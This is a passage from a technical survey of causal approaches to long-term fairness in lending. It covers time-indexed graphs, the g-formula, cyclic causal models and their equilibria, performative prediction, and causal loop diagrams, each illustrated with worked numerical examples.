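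The definitions also omit an effect that auditors may need to measure. If the lender penalises group 1 in the first year, the smaller loan harms borrowers' creditworthiness and lowers their second loan by $200. This effect follows the path A → D₁ → Y₁ → W₂ → X₂ → D₂. The short-term measure for the second year excludes it because it began in the first, and the long-term measure counts only paths that start with people's features. The omission does no harm if the lender satisfies the short-term requirement every year, because there is then no penalty to affect later loans. An auditor investigating a lender that broke the requirement would have to add this path.

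### Are people better off?

Fair decisions at a future date do not guarantee that people will be equally well off. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies counterfactual fairness to a person's future status instead of to the model's prediction. A model meets this criterion if, for example, the person's later ability to repay would have been the same had they belonged to the other group.

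They prove that an ordinary counterfactually fair model generally fails this test. Suppose that a person would have been better able to repay in the other group, and that people respond to a prediction according to their unobserved factors. A counterfactually fair model gives the person and their counterpart in the other group the same prediction. Since the two also share their unobserved factors, they respond in the same way, and the original difference between them remains. In the lending example, equal average loans similarly left the gap in creditworthiness at 10 points.

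Their remedy is to give people different incentives to improve. In a linear model, they make each person's incentive proportional to the status their counterpart would have. Leaving out terms that are the same for both, someone with a status of 2 whose counterpart has a status of 3 would improve by 3 and the counterpart by 2, so both would end up at 5. In a test on 1,000 simulated people, this removed an average future gap of 1.296 that an ordinary model and a counterfactually fair one both left unchanged. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.064, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model and 0.520 for the counterfactually fair one.

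The exact cancellation requires the analyst to know how strongly people respond to the model, and it assumes everyone responds by the same rule. Zuo and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, which only requires the future gap to be smaller than the present one. That seems a more realistic aim for a lender, who can't see how each applicant would have fared in another group.

#### Equal progress

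A lender could instead aim for the same expected total change in qualifications, such as credit scores, for both groups over the whole period. Lear and Zhang (2025) call this qualification-gain parity in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*.

They divide any difference in progress into three parts by comparing the actual policy with two imaginary ones. Under the first, the bank refuses everyone. Under the second, people's scores develop as they would under the actual policy, but the analyst counts only the progress each person would have made that year without a loan.

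Suppose someone with a score of 600 gains 10 points in a year with a loan and 2 without. At 610, they gain 9 with a loan and 1 without. If the bank approves them in both years, they gain 19 points. If it refuses them in both years, they gain 4, assuming the yearly gain without a loan stays at 2 points until they reach 610. Under the second imaginary policy, they gain 2 points at 600 and 1 at 610, a total of 3.

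| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: what each loan adds in the year it is made | 19 − 3 | 16 |
| Indirect: how earlier loans change later progress | 3 − 4 | −1 |
| Spurious: progress that needs no loans | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 19 |

For each part, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives one of the three components of the gap. "Spurious" means something different here than in Rho and colleagues' COMPAS study, where it described an association created by a confounder.

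The direct component is closely related to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If the two groups also have the same distribution of benefits over time, benefit fairness makes the direct component zero. If the distributions differ, benefit fairness conflicts with the aim of making the direct component zero.

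Lear and Zhang tested two versions of their method in a loan simulation with three settings, using repayment rates estimated from real loan data. Both versions left smaller differences in progress between the groups than three existing methods did. The version without benefit fairness was also fairly competitive on profit. Training reduced the direct component more effectively than the indirect one, which suggests that a lender can change a loan's effect this year more easily than its effect on later progress.

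Equal progress has a weakness as a definition of fairness, since two groups that start 10 points apart and improve equally are still 10 points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore add the initial gap to their measure, so the disadvantaged group must progress further. They also note an earlier finding that long-term fairness can conflict with a ban on using the protected attribute directly.

The lending example shows how large the conflict can be. If group 1 borrows g thousand dollars more than group 0 on average, its creditworthiness gap in the second year is 10 − 0.2g points. Group 1 would have to borrow $5,000 more than group 0 on average to narrow the gap by one point, and $50,000 more to close it in a year. A lender who ignores group membership and favours better records would instead lend less to group 1.

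Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reach a more general version of this result in *Tier Balancing*. Their DAG links each period to the next through an unobserved "tier", such as a borrower's socio-economic status, and they aim to make tier independent of the protected attribute. They prove that, under the dynamics they specify, a single round of decisions generally cannot achieve this.

### Simulating many possible futures

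A simulation that calculates each step from earlier ones can be written as a time-indexed graph. Researchers often use simulations like this when they can't follow people for years. In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used simulations built with Google's *ML-fairness-gym* to study the long-term fairness of lending and other decisions. The software provides components for simulating a decision-maker and the society around it. Lear and Zhang later used its lending environment.

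In May 2026, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* described as settled the main lesson of the early studies, that enforcing fairness at every step may cause harm in the long run. But simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, so it matters which assumptions drive the results.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) runs a simulation under many combinations of assumptions, then uses regression to see which assumptions matter most. Its lending case tests 768 combinations of lending policy, the bank's losses from default, and the changes in credit scores after repayment or default. The gap in approval rates grew by an average of more than 10 percentage points in about 17% of the combinations.

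The choice between maximising profit and enforcing equal opportunity accounted for 77% of the variation in the results, and the gap grew less under profit maximisation. She and colleagues measured the largest increase in the gap from its starting level, so a bank that begins with a 40-point gap and keeps it has a perfect score. The smaller increase therefore doesn't mean that profit maximisation was fairer overall, and a regulator would also need to know the size of the gap.

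Their simulation of predictive policing covered 105 combinations, and average unfairness in the allocation of patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The most important assumption was how much crime the police discover outside the places they target, which accounted for 69% of the variation. That agrees with the urn model of policing, in which crimes reported by residents limit the runaway feedback. However, the 69% depends on the range of values tested. The simulation varied the discovery rate outside targeted areas from 20% to 50%, and a narrower range would have made that rate seem less important.

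### Choosing the step and the horizon

Dating each variable removes the loop only if the time step is short enough. In the earlier example of monthly loan reviews, when the data were averaged over a year, loans and credit records affected each other within the same year. Separate nodes for 2024 and 2025 would still leave a loop within each year.

How quickly an action works also matters to rejected applicants who want to know how to qualify for a loan. Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that advice to these applicants should account for how long each change takes. Advice that ignores time may be impractical and risks worsening inequality for disadvantaged groups.

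The choice of time horizon can change whether a model is judged fair. In Hu and Zhang's test on credit-card customers, the equal opportunity model had a long-term unfairness of 0.006 in the first round but 0.295 in the fourth, so an auditor who checked only the first round would have passed it. There is no neutral way to choose the final date, because a lender, a borrower and a government may care about different periods.

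A longer horizon requires more data. Hu and Zhang assume that the historical data cover at least as many rounds as the horizon. Credit bureaus may have such records, but an employer usually knows little about applicants after it rejects them. *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* describes one way to fill in missing measurements, but the method depends on assumptions about the people whose data are missing. Those who stop applying for loans because they expect a refusal may differ from those who continue. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that a common approach to learning from incomplete outcomes assumes that decisions don't influence later applicants, which removes the feedback loop.

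The analyst must also decide what stays the same over time. In *Tier Balancing*, the lender may change its rule every year, but the process by which loans and repayment affect a person's circumstances is fixed. The justification is that society changes more slowly than lending decisions are made. The assumption is reasonable over a few months, but less so over a decade that includes a recession or a new credit-scoring law.

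### More paths to judge

In the lending graph, the number of directed paths from A to the loan grows quickly with time. There are 3 in the first year, 8 in the second and 23 in the third. By the tenth year there are 49,208, too many for anyone to decide separately whether each one is fair.

A practical solution is to judge the fairness of each kind of arrow. The three-year graph has only nine kinds, and an analyst who considers the lender's use of group membership unfair can apply that judgement in every year. But including more than one year raises new questions, such as whether today's lender should be responsible for the effects of a first loan decision made by a different bank. The answer may differ between a lawsuit against one bank and a study of the whole credit market.

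Treating some paths differently from others can also make an effect impossible to measure. Suppose an analyst accepts that low creditworthiness in the first year persists into the second, but objects to the additional harm it causes by reducing the first loan. First-year creditworthiness is then on both a fair path and an unfair one. Avin and colleagues called such a variable a recanting witness, and even experiments cannot determine the effect in this case. Hu and Zhang recognise that this can happen in their framework and suggest calculating upper and lower bounds on the effect.

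### When a past decision changes a confounder

Ordinary adjustment can fail in a time-indexed graph even if the analyst has measured every necessary variable. For example, an analyst might want to estimate the combined effect of two years of loans on later repayment. The second-year credit record confounds the second loan's effect, because it influences the lender's decision and is associated with repayment. But it is also an effect of the first loan. Ignoring the record leaves the second loan's effect confounded, while adjusting for it in the usual way removes part of the first loan's effect from the estimate.

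Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of the HIV drug zidovudine. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, predicts both treatment and survival, but earlier treatment also affects the count. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (El Bouchattaoui, 2025) shows the general case, in which past treatments and responses confound the relationship between the next treatment and its result.

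The statistician James Robins developed a solution called the g-formula. With a first decision d₁, a later record x₂ and a second decision d₂, it is

p(y | do(d₁, d₂)) = sum over x₂ of p(y | d₁, x₂, d₂) · p(x₂ | d₁)

This simple version assumes that nothing confounds the first decision, and that the second decision depends only on the record and the first decision. It uses p(x₂ | d₁), the distribution of records people would have after the first decision, where the back-door formula would use p(x₂), the distribution of records in the whole population.

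Suppose a lender approves half of its first-year applicants at random. A year later, 80% of those who got loans have good records, compared with 40% of those who did not. The lender then approves 90% of people with good records and 20% of people with poor ones. Among people who get both loans, 90% of those with good records and 60% of those with poor records repay the second. What share would repay the second loan if the lender approved everyone in both years?

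| Method | Share with good records | Estimated repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at people who got both loans | 95% | 88% |
| Adjust for records in the whole population | 60% | 78% |
| g-formula | 80% | 84% |

The first estimate is too high because the lender gave second loans mostly to people with good records. The second is too low because half of the population had no first loan to improve their records. Only the g-formula uses the right share of people with good records, which is the 80% who would have them if everyone got the first loan.

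*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* gives a medical example with hypothetical data, in which the true risk for people who are never exposed is 66%. Adjusting for the intermediate condition in the usual way gives 59%. Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove this bias. Software such as the R package *gfoRmula* can do the correct calculation.

The method becomes harder to use over longer periods. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives the formula for three dates, which requires averaging over the possible measurements at each date, given everything before it. This usually means fitting a separate model for each date. If a credit record contains income, debts and late payments, the analyst must model all of them together. The formula also requires that no other information, such as an impression from an interview, affected the lender's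 decisions in any year.

### Two rules that fit the same follow-up

Even with the right graph, an analyst can be wrong about the equations. The lending example has used the rule

next year's W = 0.6W + Y − 3A

Suppose another analyst proposes

next year's W = 0.9W + Y

and leaves everything else the same. Under the first rule, creditworthiness fades fairly quickly, but outside pressures such as lower wages hold group 1 back every year. Under the second, it lasts longer and there are no further outside pressures.

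| Year | Gap under the first rule | Gap under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| 3 | −13.24 | −13.78 |

A study that follows the two groups for one year cannot distinguish these rules. If c is the share of creditworthiness that persists and k is the outside pressure on group 1, any values that satisfy 10c + k = 9 give the same gap in the second year. But the rules have different policy implications. Under the first rule, removing the outside pressure in the first year would reduce the second year's gap from 11.8 points to 8.8, while under the second there is no such pressure to remove. The gap also eventually levels off under the first rule but keeps growing under the second.

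With individual data, the analyst could tell the rules apart sooner if creditworthiness were observable, because comparing people in the same group would show how much of it persists. But the analyst sees only credit records, and random errors in those records make creditworthiness appear to fade faster than it does. The analyst could then mistake the second rule for the first.

With a second follow-up, the analyst could determine both c and k if neither had changed in the meantime, although the difference in the third year is only 0.54 points, or $270 on the average loan. To test whether c or k had changed, the analyst would need at least one more year of data.

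## Which models keep the loop, and at what cost?

An analyst using a time-indexed graph has to calculate year by year to find out whether the gap in creditworthiness (W) levels off. It does if next year's W is 0.6W + Y − 3A (the 0.6 rule), but it keeps growing if next year's W is 0.9W + Y (the 0.9 rule). A cyclic causal model has a single node for each variable, includes Lam's arrow from the outcome Y back to W, and describes the state where the process settles. Saha and Rathore explain that one natural way to read the model's equations is as update rules that give each variable's next value from the current values. The solution is then the point to which repeated updating converges.

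Two other approaches keep the loop. Performative prediction is a theory of what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. A causal loop diagram shows the direction of each influence but leaves out its size.

### The lending loop at rest

An equilibrium is a state that the process, once in it, reproduces from one round to the next. In the lending example, the lender's penalty and the credit bureau's bias together give group 1 an average loan of D = 0.5(W − 4) − 2, or 0.5W − 4, relative to everyone else. The outcome is Y = 0.1W + 0.2D, or 0.2W − 0.8. Under the 0.6 rule,

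next year's W = 0.6W + Y − 3 = 0.8W − 3.8

At equilibrium, W is the same in both years, so W = −19 and D = −13.5. The creditworthiness gap starts at 10 points and settles at 19, and the loan gap settles at $13,500.

Without the penalty and the bureau's bias, next year's W would be 0.8W − 3, and the gaps would settle at 15 points and $7,500. The unfair treatment therefore lowers the average loan in group 1 by $6,000 in the long run. An analyst who drew a one-period graph at the equilibrium would report only $4,000, because that graph takes the 19-point gap as given. The other $2,000 comes from the 4 points of creditworthiness that group 1 lost because of the unfair treatment.

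A reform's effect depends on whether it sets the credit record directly or corrects how the bureau produces the record. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains that setting a variable in a loop removes its equation, which breaks the loop. If a regulator fixed group 1's average record 4 points above its equilibrium value, loans would rise by $2,000 and no further, because records would no longer respond to anything. If the bureau instead stopped making its 4-point error, loans would eventually rise by $3,000, because larger loans would improve creditworthiness, which would improve the records again.

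The process approaches equilibrium slowly, closing a fifth of the remaining distance each year and half of it in about three years. If the lender and the bureau reformed after the gaps had settled, the loan gap would fall from $13,500 to $9,500 at once and then fall gradually towards $7,500. A court deciding a claim about two years of loans would need the yearly figures.

An analyst can also choose the final state and work back to the rule that produces it. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) does this for populations whose features change at random from one period to the next. It looks for a policy under which the population converges to a distribution that satisfies a chosen fairness requirement. In the lending example, the rule D = 0.5X + 7A permanently keeps average loans equal and the creditworthiness gap at 10 points. To close that gap and keep it closed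 despite the outside pressure on group 1, the lender would have to lend that group's members an average of $15,000 more than everyone else, indefinitely.

#### An equilibrium the process never reaches

Under the 0.9 rule, next year's W is 1.1W − 0.8. The same algebra gives W = +8 and D = 0, so group 1 would be 8 points more creditworthy than everyone else but would get equal loans. Without the penalty and the bureau's bias, W and D would both be zero at equilibrium. An analyst comparing the two equilibria would conclude that the unfair treatment has no effect on loans.

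Starting from a gap of −10, the process never approaches either equilibrium, because its distance from equilibrium grows by 10% each year, whereas under the 0.6 rule it shrinks by 20% each year. By the tenth year, the creditworthiness gap is 34.4 points and the loan gap is about $21,200, of which $9,400 comes from the unfair treatment.

Anyone who reports an equilibrium therefore has to check that this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. One year of follow-up is not enough to check this, because both rules fit that year's data.

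### Simple models

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of models, called simple, that may contain loops but keep most of the convenient properties of DAGs. A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable for every set of its variables, meaning that the equations for each set have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. The definition allows exceptions for values of the unobserved factors that have zero probability. All acyclic models are simple.

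The definition covers every set of variables because an intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others to adjust. If the equations for whichever variables are left have one solution, every intervention has one result. An analyst can also drop variables from a simple model without changing the results for the rest. Counterfactuals can be computed by making a second copy of the equations with the same unobserved factors, changing the copy and solving both.

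We write the lending loop as a cyclic model by solving W = 0.6W + Y − 3A for W, which gives W = 2.5Y − 7.5A. With the usual equations for X, D and Y, this model is simple. The 0.9 rule gives W = 10Y, and that model is not simple, although its full set of equations has one solution. Suppose a regulator fixes the loan gap at $5,000, so D = −5. Then Y = 0.1W − 1, and W = 10Y becomes W = W − 10, which has no solution. In practice, this policy would widen the creditworthiness gap by a point every year without end.

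A simple model can still have an equilibrium that the process never reaches. If the 0.9 were 0.95, the model would be simple, but the distance from the equilibrium would grow by 15% each year.

#### Counterfactuals in a loop

Saha and Rathore give a condition that rules out this problem when the equations are update rules. Take any two states of the system with the same unobserved factors, and update every variable once. The condition requires

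distance after the update ≤ κ × distance before it

for some fixed κ below 1. The model is then simple, and repeated updating converges to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

The condition provably still holds after interventions that multiply a variable's mechanism by a number between −1 and 1 and add a constant. Removing the lender's penalty is one such intervention, since it adds $2,000 to each loan in group 1 and leaves the rest of the lender's rule unchanged. For a larger multiplier, the analyst has to check that the multiplier times κ is still below 1.

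In their worked example, a household's consumption C and income I affect each other:

C = 0.5I + 1 + E_C,  I = 0.4C + 0.5 + E_I

where E_C and E_I are unobserved factors. A reform multiplies the income mechanism by 0.8 and adds 1. After inferring a household's unobserved factors from its actual consumption and income, they find that its new income would be about 1.19 + 0.76 times its old one. A household with an income of 1 would move to 1.95, and one with an income of 2 would move to 2.71. The same method applied to the lending loop shows that every member of group 1 would eventually get a loan $6,000 larger if the lender and the bureau had treated them fairly. The amount is the same for everyone because the equations are linear.

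The condition is stricter than it needs to be. The lending equations fail it as written, because a one-point change in creditworthiness changes the record by a full point. Substituting until only W remains gives 0.8W − 3.8, which satisfies the condition with κ = 0.8. Saha and Rathore acknowledge that many realistic systems may violate the condition in some states and still have one equilibrium. A lender with a cutoff of 620 is one example, because a tiny change in the score can turn a refusal into a loan.

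### Reading independence off a loop

In a DAG, holding a non-collider fixed blocks any path through it. Bongers and colleagues show how this rule can fail in a loop. In lending terms, let P be the bureau's policy on debt and Q the lender's appetite for risk, which vary independently across regions, and let

X = P·D + U_X,  D = Q·X + U_D

P and Q are dependent among people with the same record and the same loan, although the ordinary rule implies that they are independent. The joint probability density of the four variables contains the factor |1 − PQ|, which comes from solving the two equations together. This factor cannot be written as a function of P times a function of Q. In a linear loop, the corresponding factor is a constant, so the ordinary rule still works.

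In models with loops, σ-separation, which Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij introduced in 2017, replaces d-separation. *Relational Causal Models with Cycles* (2022) gives the definition. σ-separation treats colliders as d-separation does. Conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if one of its arrows on that path points to a node outside its loop, meaning a node with no directed path back to it. Bongers and colleagues prove that this rule is valid if each loop in the model has a unique solution.

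The new rule is safer but gives an auditor fewer independences to test. In Lam's graph with the added arrow from Y to W, the variables W, X, D and Y all belong to one loop, so holding any of them fixed blocks no paths. The rule therefore implies no independence between group membership and the decision, even if the lender ignores group membership. If the loop is linear and its unobserved factors are independent, the auditor can use the ordinary rule, which implies that the decision should be unrelated to group membership among people with the same creditworthiness, record and outcome. But to test this, the auditor would have to measure creditworthiness.

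These guarantees do not apply to loops with several equilibria. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* reported in 2025 that, to its authors' knowledge, no general separation rule covered such loops, and it aimed to provide one.

### What a fairness measure would need

The lending calculation suggests a way to define discrimination in a loop. The analyst lists the unfair arrows out of A, removes A from the corresponding equations, solves the loop again and compares the two equilibria. In the example, the unfair effect is −6. Because the method works arrow by arrow, the analyst doesn't have to list the infinitely many paths that a loop creates from A to the decision.

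Both versions of the model must have a unique equilibrium that the process reaches. The analyst also has to decide whether today's lender is responsible for harm that feeds back through the loop, including harm from loans that other lenders made. Estimating the equations is harder still, because few independences hold between variables in a loop and creditworthiness is unobserved.

Nobody appears to have published such a measure since Tang and colleagues noted the field's lack of cyclic models. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* comes closest, but its target is a requirement for the final distribution and does not separate the part of a gap that comes from discrimination. Interventions and counterfactuals are already well defined for simple models, so the larger obstacle is probably getting evidence that a real credit market has settled. In the lending example,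 conditions could easily change before the process was even halfway to settling.

### Retraining as a search for a stable model

A bank that retrains its model every year may never write down a causal graph. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this situation in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, like the self-fulfilling default forecast described earlier.

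Let θ stand for the model's parameters and data(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that follows when the bank uses that model. Retraining is then

next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average error on data(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use. The two can differ because retraining holds the data fixed, while finding the optimal model requires accounting for how each model changes the data.

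Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε measures how strongly people respond to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by 1, the distributions they lead to differ by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the least average distance by which one would have to move people's data to turn one into the other.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes when the data or the parameters change.
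- γ is the minimum curvature of the error function. When it is large, one model is clearly best, and a small change in the data cannot move that best model far.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This is the same kind of check as the one on the lending loop, except that each step is a round of retraining instead of a year.

Without such a condition, retraining can cycle forever. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above 50%, and that this care always prevents readmission, while all other patients return. If the model forecasts 0% for everyone, nobody gets extra care and every patient returns, so the retrained model forecasts 100%. The hospital then gives everyone extra care, nobody returns, and the next model forecasts 0% again.

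#### A calibrated model can widen a gap

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same formulas describe a lender who forecasts default from group membership alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would default if the lender forecast 50% for both. For each percentage point the lender raises or lowers a group's forecast, that group's actual default rate moves 0.3 points in the same direction.

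| Lender's model | Forecasts (group 1, group 0) | Actual defaults (group 1, group 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% |
| After one retraining | 60%, 40% | 63%, 37% |
| Stable | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% |
| Optimal | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, yet it widens the gap in defaults from 20 to almost 29 points. The optimal model exaggerates the difference and widens the gap to 35 points, because outcomes are easier to predict when the groups are further apart. A lender could therefore reduce its forecasting errors by making the groups more unequal. Fybish and Susnjak discuss the related concept of "performative power", which measures how far a firm can influence people's behaviour. They note that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards outcomes that profit the firm more.

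#### Stable models that exclude or misjudge people

The basic theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. The lending example violates this assumption, because creditworthiness carries over from year to year and the same rule produces different gaps in the second and third years. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, use an extended version of the theory in which new data depend on both the model and the previous data. They show two ways a stable model can be unfair.

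In one example, 70% of users belong to a group whose value is always 1 and 30% to a group whose value is always 0. A model that predicts one number for everyone starts at 0.7, which is closer to the larger group's value. Users leave when predictions are poor, so the smaller group shrinks, the prediction moves further from 0, and more of the group's members leave until none remain.

In the other example, people are qualified if their original score is at least 0.5, but they can raise their scores before the decision, and one group can raise them much more than the other. The model's threshold rises in response from 0.5 to 0.625. It then correctly classifies everyone in the group that can raise its scores more and about 88% of the other group. All the errors are rejections of qualified people, so the model rejects nearly a quarter of the qualified members of the group with fewer resources.

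Adding a standard fairness method to each round of retraining can prevent the process from converging. One such method trains the model for the least favourable mix of groups close to the current one. In Jin and colleagues' example, the model then favours each group in turn, and its parameter alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. Penalising the variation in error between groups can also fail, because the penalty can remove the curvature that convergence requires.

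Their remedy is to add ρ times the average of the groups' squared errors to the quantity that training minimises. This gives extra weight to groups with large errors and preserves the curvature. Convergence requires

ε(1 + (2ρm + 1)β/γ) < 1

where m is the largest possible error and ρ sets the strength of the fairness penalty. If β = γ and m = 1, the process can tolerate an ε of up to 0.5 with no penalty but only up to 0.25 when ρ = 1. A stronger fairness penalty is therefore guaranteed to settle only if people respond less to the model.

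Jin and colleagues tested this remedy and two variants on synthetic data, on credit records with borrowers grouped by age, and on images of handwritten digits. All three methods reduced unfairness, but some runs were unstable on the images, where a neural network broke the theorem's assumptions. The researchers simulated people's responses in every test.

This approach has the advantage of not requiring a known causal model, which Jin and colleagues consider a strong assumption in earlier work such as Hu and Zhang's. But without a graph, equal errors are weak evidence about discrimination, because a lender can predict defaults as accurately for people it overcharges as for everyone else.

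Hu and Zhang's method combines retraining with a causal graph. *COPF* (2026) also uses a causal criterion under feedback. It monitors and controls counterfactual fairness in a system that recommends new links in a network, where the recommendations change the network.

### Causal loop diagrams

Lam represents the feedback with causal loop diagrams, and credits the systems theorist Jay Forrester with pioneering them. Each arrow is marked plus if the two variables change in the same direction (higher creditworthiness leads to a better record) or minus if they change in opposite directions (a higher interest rate leads to less repayment).

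A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, because a change comes back in the same direction and adds to itself, and balancing if the number is odd, because the change comes back reversed. In the lending example, the loop from creditworthiness through the record, the loan and the outcome has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. The fading of creditworthiness acts as a balancing loop.

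Both lending rules have these two loops and the same signed diagram, but the gap levels off under the 0.6 rule and grows without limit under the 0.9 rule. Outcomes add 0.2W each year under both rules, while fading removes 0.4W under the 0.6 rule and 0.1W under the 0.9 rule.

#### Three archetypes

Lam builds a model of fairness from three archetypes, which are common patterns of loops.

"Success to the successful" describes two equally capable groups that compete for the same resources. The group that starts with more achieves more, which seems to justify giving it even more, while the other group declines. Lam identifies this pattern with fairness through unawareness, since a lender who looks only at applicants' records rewards past success.

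"Limits to success" adds a constraint that slows a group's growth as it gains resources. For example, a wealthy group may run out of good investments. Lam argues that such limits give the less successful group a chance to catch up.

"Shifting the burden", which Lam also calls addiction, describes a problem with a slow internal solution and a quick external one. People come to depend on the quick solution because it relieves the symptom and draws attention away from the slow one. For Lam, the external solution is affirmative action, and the internal one is for the disadvantaged group to improve its qualifications. If a lender approves applicants who aren't creditworthy, some default, their group's outcomes get worse, and demands for stronger intervention grow.

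### Does affirmative action help first and harm later?

Lam concludes from these loops that affirmative action equalises decisions in the short term but leaves the disadvantaged group worse off in the long term. Unawareness supposedly does the opposite, since the disparity under it starts negative and ends at zero. Lam presents these as claims about what happens, separate from judgements about what is fair.

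The conclusion depends on which loops Lam drew and how strong Lam assumed them to be. Under unawareness, Lam assumes that a negative and a positive long-term influence on the disparity sum to zero, but the sum could be negative, positive or zero, depending on magnitudes that Lam does not estimate. Under affirmative action, the limits on the advantaged group's success could also narrow the gap, but Lam assumes that the harm from dependence is larger.

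The table shows how much the equilibrium gap in creditworthiness depends on one arrow in the lending equations. It gives the gap under the 0.6 rule, first if larger loans improve outcomes (Y = 0.1W + 0.2D) and then if they worsen them (Y = 0.1W − 0.2D). The lender no longer penalises group 1, but the bureau is still biased.

| Lender's rule | Larger loans help | Larger loans harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores group (D = 0.5X) | −17 | −6.5 |
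| Equalises average loans (D = 0.5X + 7A) | −10 | −10 |

Affirmative action reduces the long-run gap by 7 points if loans help borrowers, but increases it by 3.5 points, as Lam expects, if loans harm them. Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores includes both cases. Lam's warning is therefore reasonable for a lender who ignores the risk of default, but it doesn't support a general conclusion about affirmative action.

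#### A model that allows either result

The economists Coate and Loury had already studied this question with a fully specified model in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, employers cannot see whether a worker is qualified and rely on an imperfect test. Workers decide whether to pay for training based on how much it improves their chances of a good job. If employers expect few members of one group to be qualified, they set a higher standard for that group. Fewer of its members may then find training worthwhile, which confirms the employers' belief even though the two groups started out identical.

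In an example with invented numbers, a good job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and training costs vary across workers, spread evenly from zero to $10,000. On the test, 60% of trained workers clearly pass and 40% get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80% clearly fail and 20% get an unclear result. Employers lose four times as much from hiring an untrained worker as they gain from hiring a trained one, so they want to hire workers with unclear results only if more than 80% of those workers are trained.

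| Situation | Share who train | Whom employers hire | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | clear passes and unclear results | 84% |
| Group 1, no policy | 60% | clear passes only | 36% |
| Group 1, equal hiring rates, stereotype ends | 80% | clear passes and unclear results | 84% |
| Group 1, equal hiring rates, stereotype persists | 20% | also three-quarters of clear fails | 84% |

The outcome in every row sustains itself. In the last row, an untrained worker has an 80% chance of being hired, so training is worth only $2,000 and just a fifth of workers pay for it. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. It occurs here only if group 1 is less than a tenth of the workforce, because otherwise employers would find it cheaper to hire fewer people from group 0.

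How the policy begins can determine which of the two results occurs. If the law requires equal hiring rates at once, when 60% of group 1 are trained, employers have to hire half of those who clearly fail. Training is then worth $4,000, so only 40% of the next cohort train, and the share keeps falling towards 20%. If the law requires employers to use the same standard for both groups, training is worth $8,000 immediately, 80% of the next cohort train, and hiring rates become equal without a quota.

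Lam's diagram includes the second mechanism, in which intervention weakens the incentive to improve, but omits the first, in which a fair standard strengthens it. Coate and Loury's model is theoretical, so it can't show which result is more common, but it does show which facts a researcher would need, such as how much training costs and how well the test detects it. A model with several equilibria is not simple in Bongers and colleagues' sense, so their guarantees would not cover it.

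#### Who draws the loops

Lam cites Donald Martin's work on a different way to produce such diagrams. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Martin and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should help draw its loops before anyone chooses data or trains a model.

Borrowers may know about influences that a lender's records omit. Someone who has stopped applying because they expect a refusal could point out the arrow from past lending decisions to whether people apply. Members of a disadvantaged group might also dispute Lam's claim that affirmative action distracts them from improving their qualifications. They might instead draw a loop in which access to credit lets them pay for training.

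Participants can improve the choice of arrows, but they cannot determine the arrows' strength. They may also disagree, and whoever runs the sessions influences which loops the diagram includes. To compare policies, someone still has to turn the diagram into equations, estimate them and test the predictions against data.

### What each approach can answer

| Question | Cyclic causal model | Performative prediction | Causal loop diagram |
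|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the eventual loan gap comes from unfair treatment? | Yes, given the equations and a stable equilibrium | No | No |
| What would one applicant's loan have been without that treatment? | Yes, if the model is simple | No | No |
| Will repeated retraining settle? | Only if the equations include the training rule | Yes, if people respond weakly enough | No |
| Which feedback might the analyst have overlooked? | No | No | It can suggest candidates |
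| How large will the gap be in three years? | Not from the equilibrium alone | Only with a known rule for how the data change | No |

To answer the question in the last row, an analyst would go back to the time-indexed graph. Under the 0.6 rule, the loan gap three years after the start is about $11,200, well below the $13,500 it eventually settles at.
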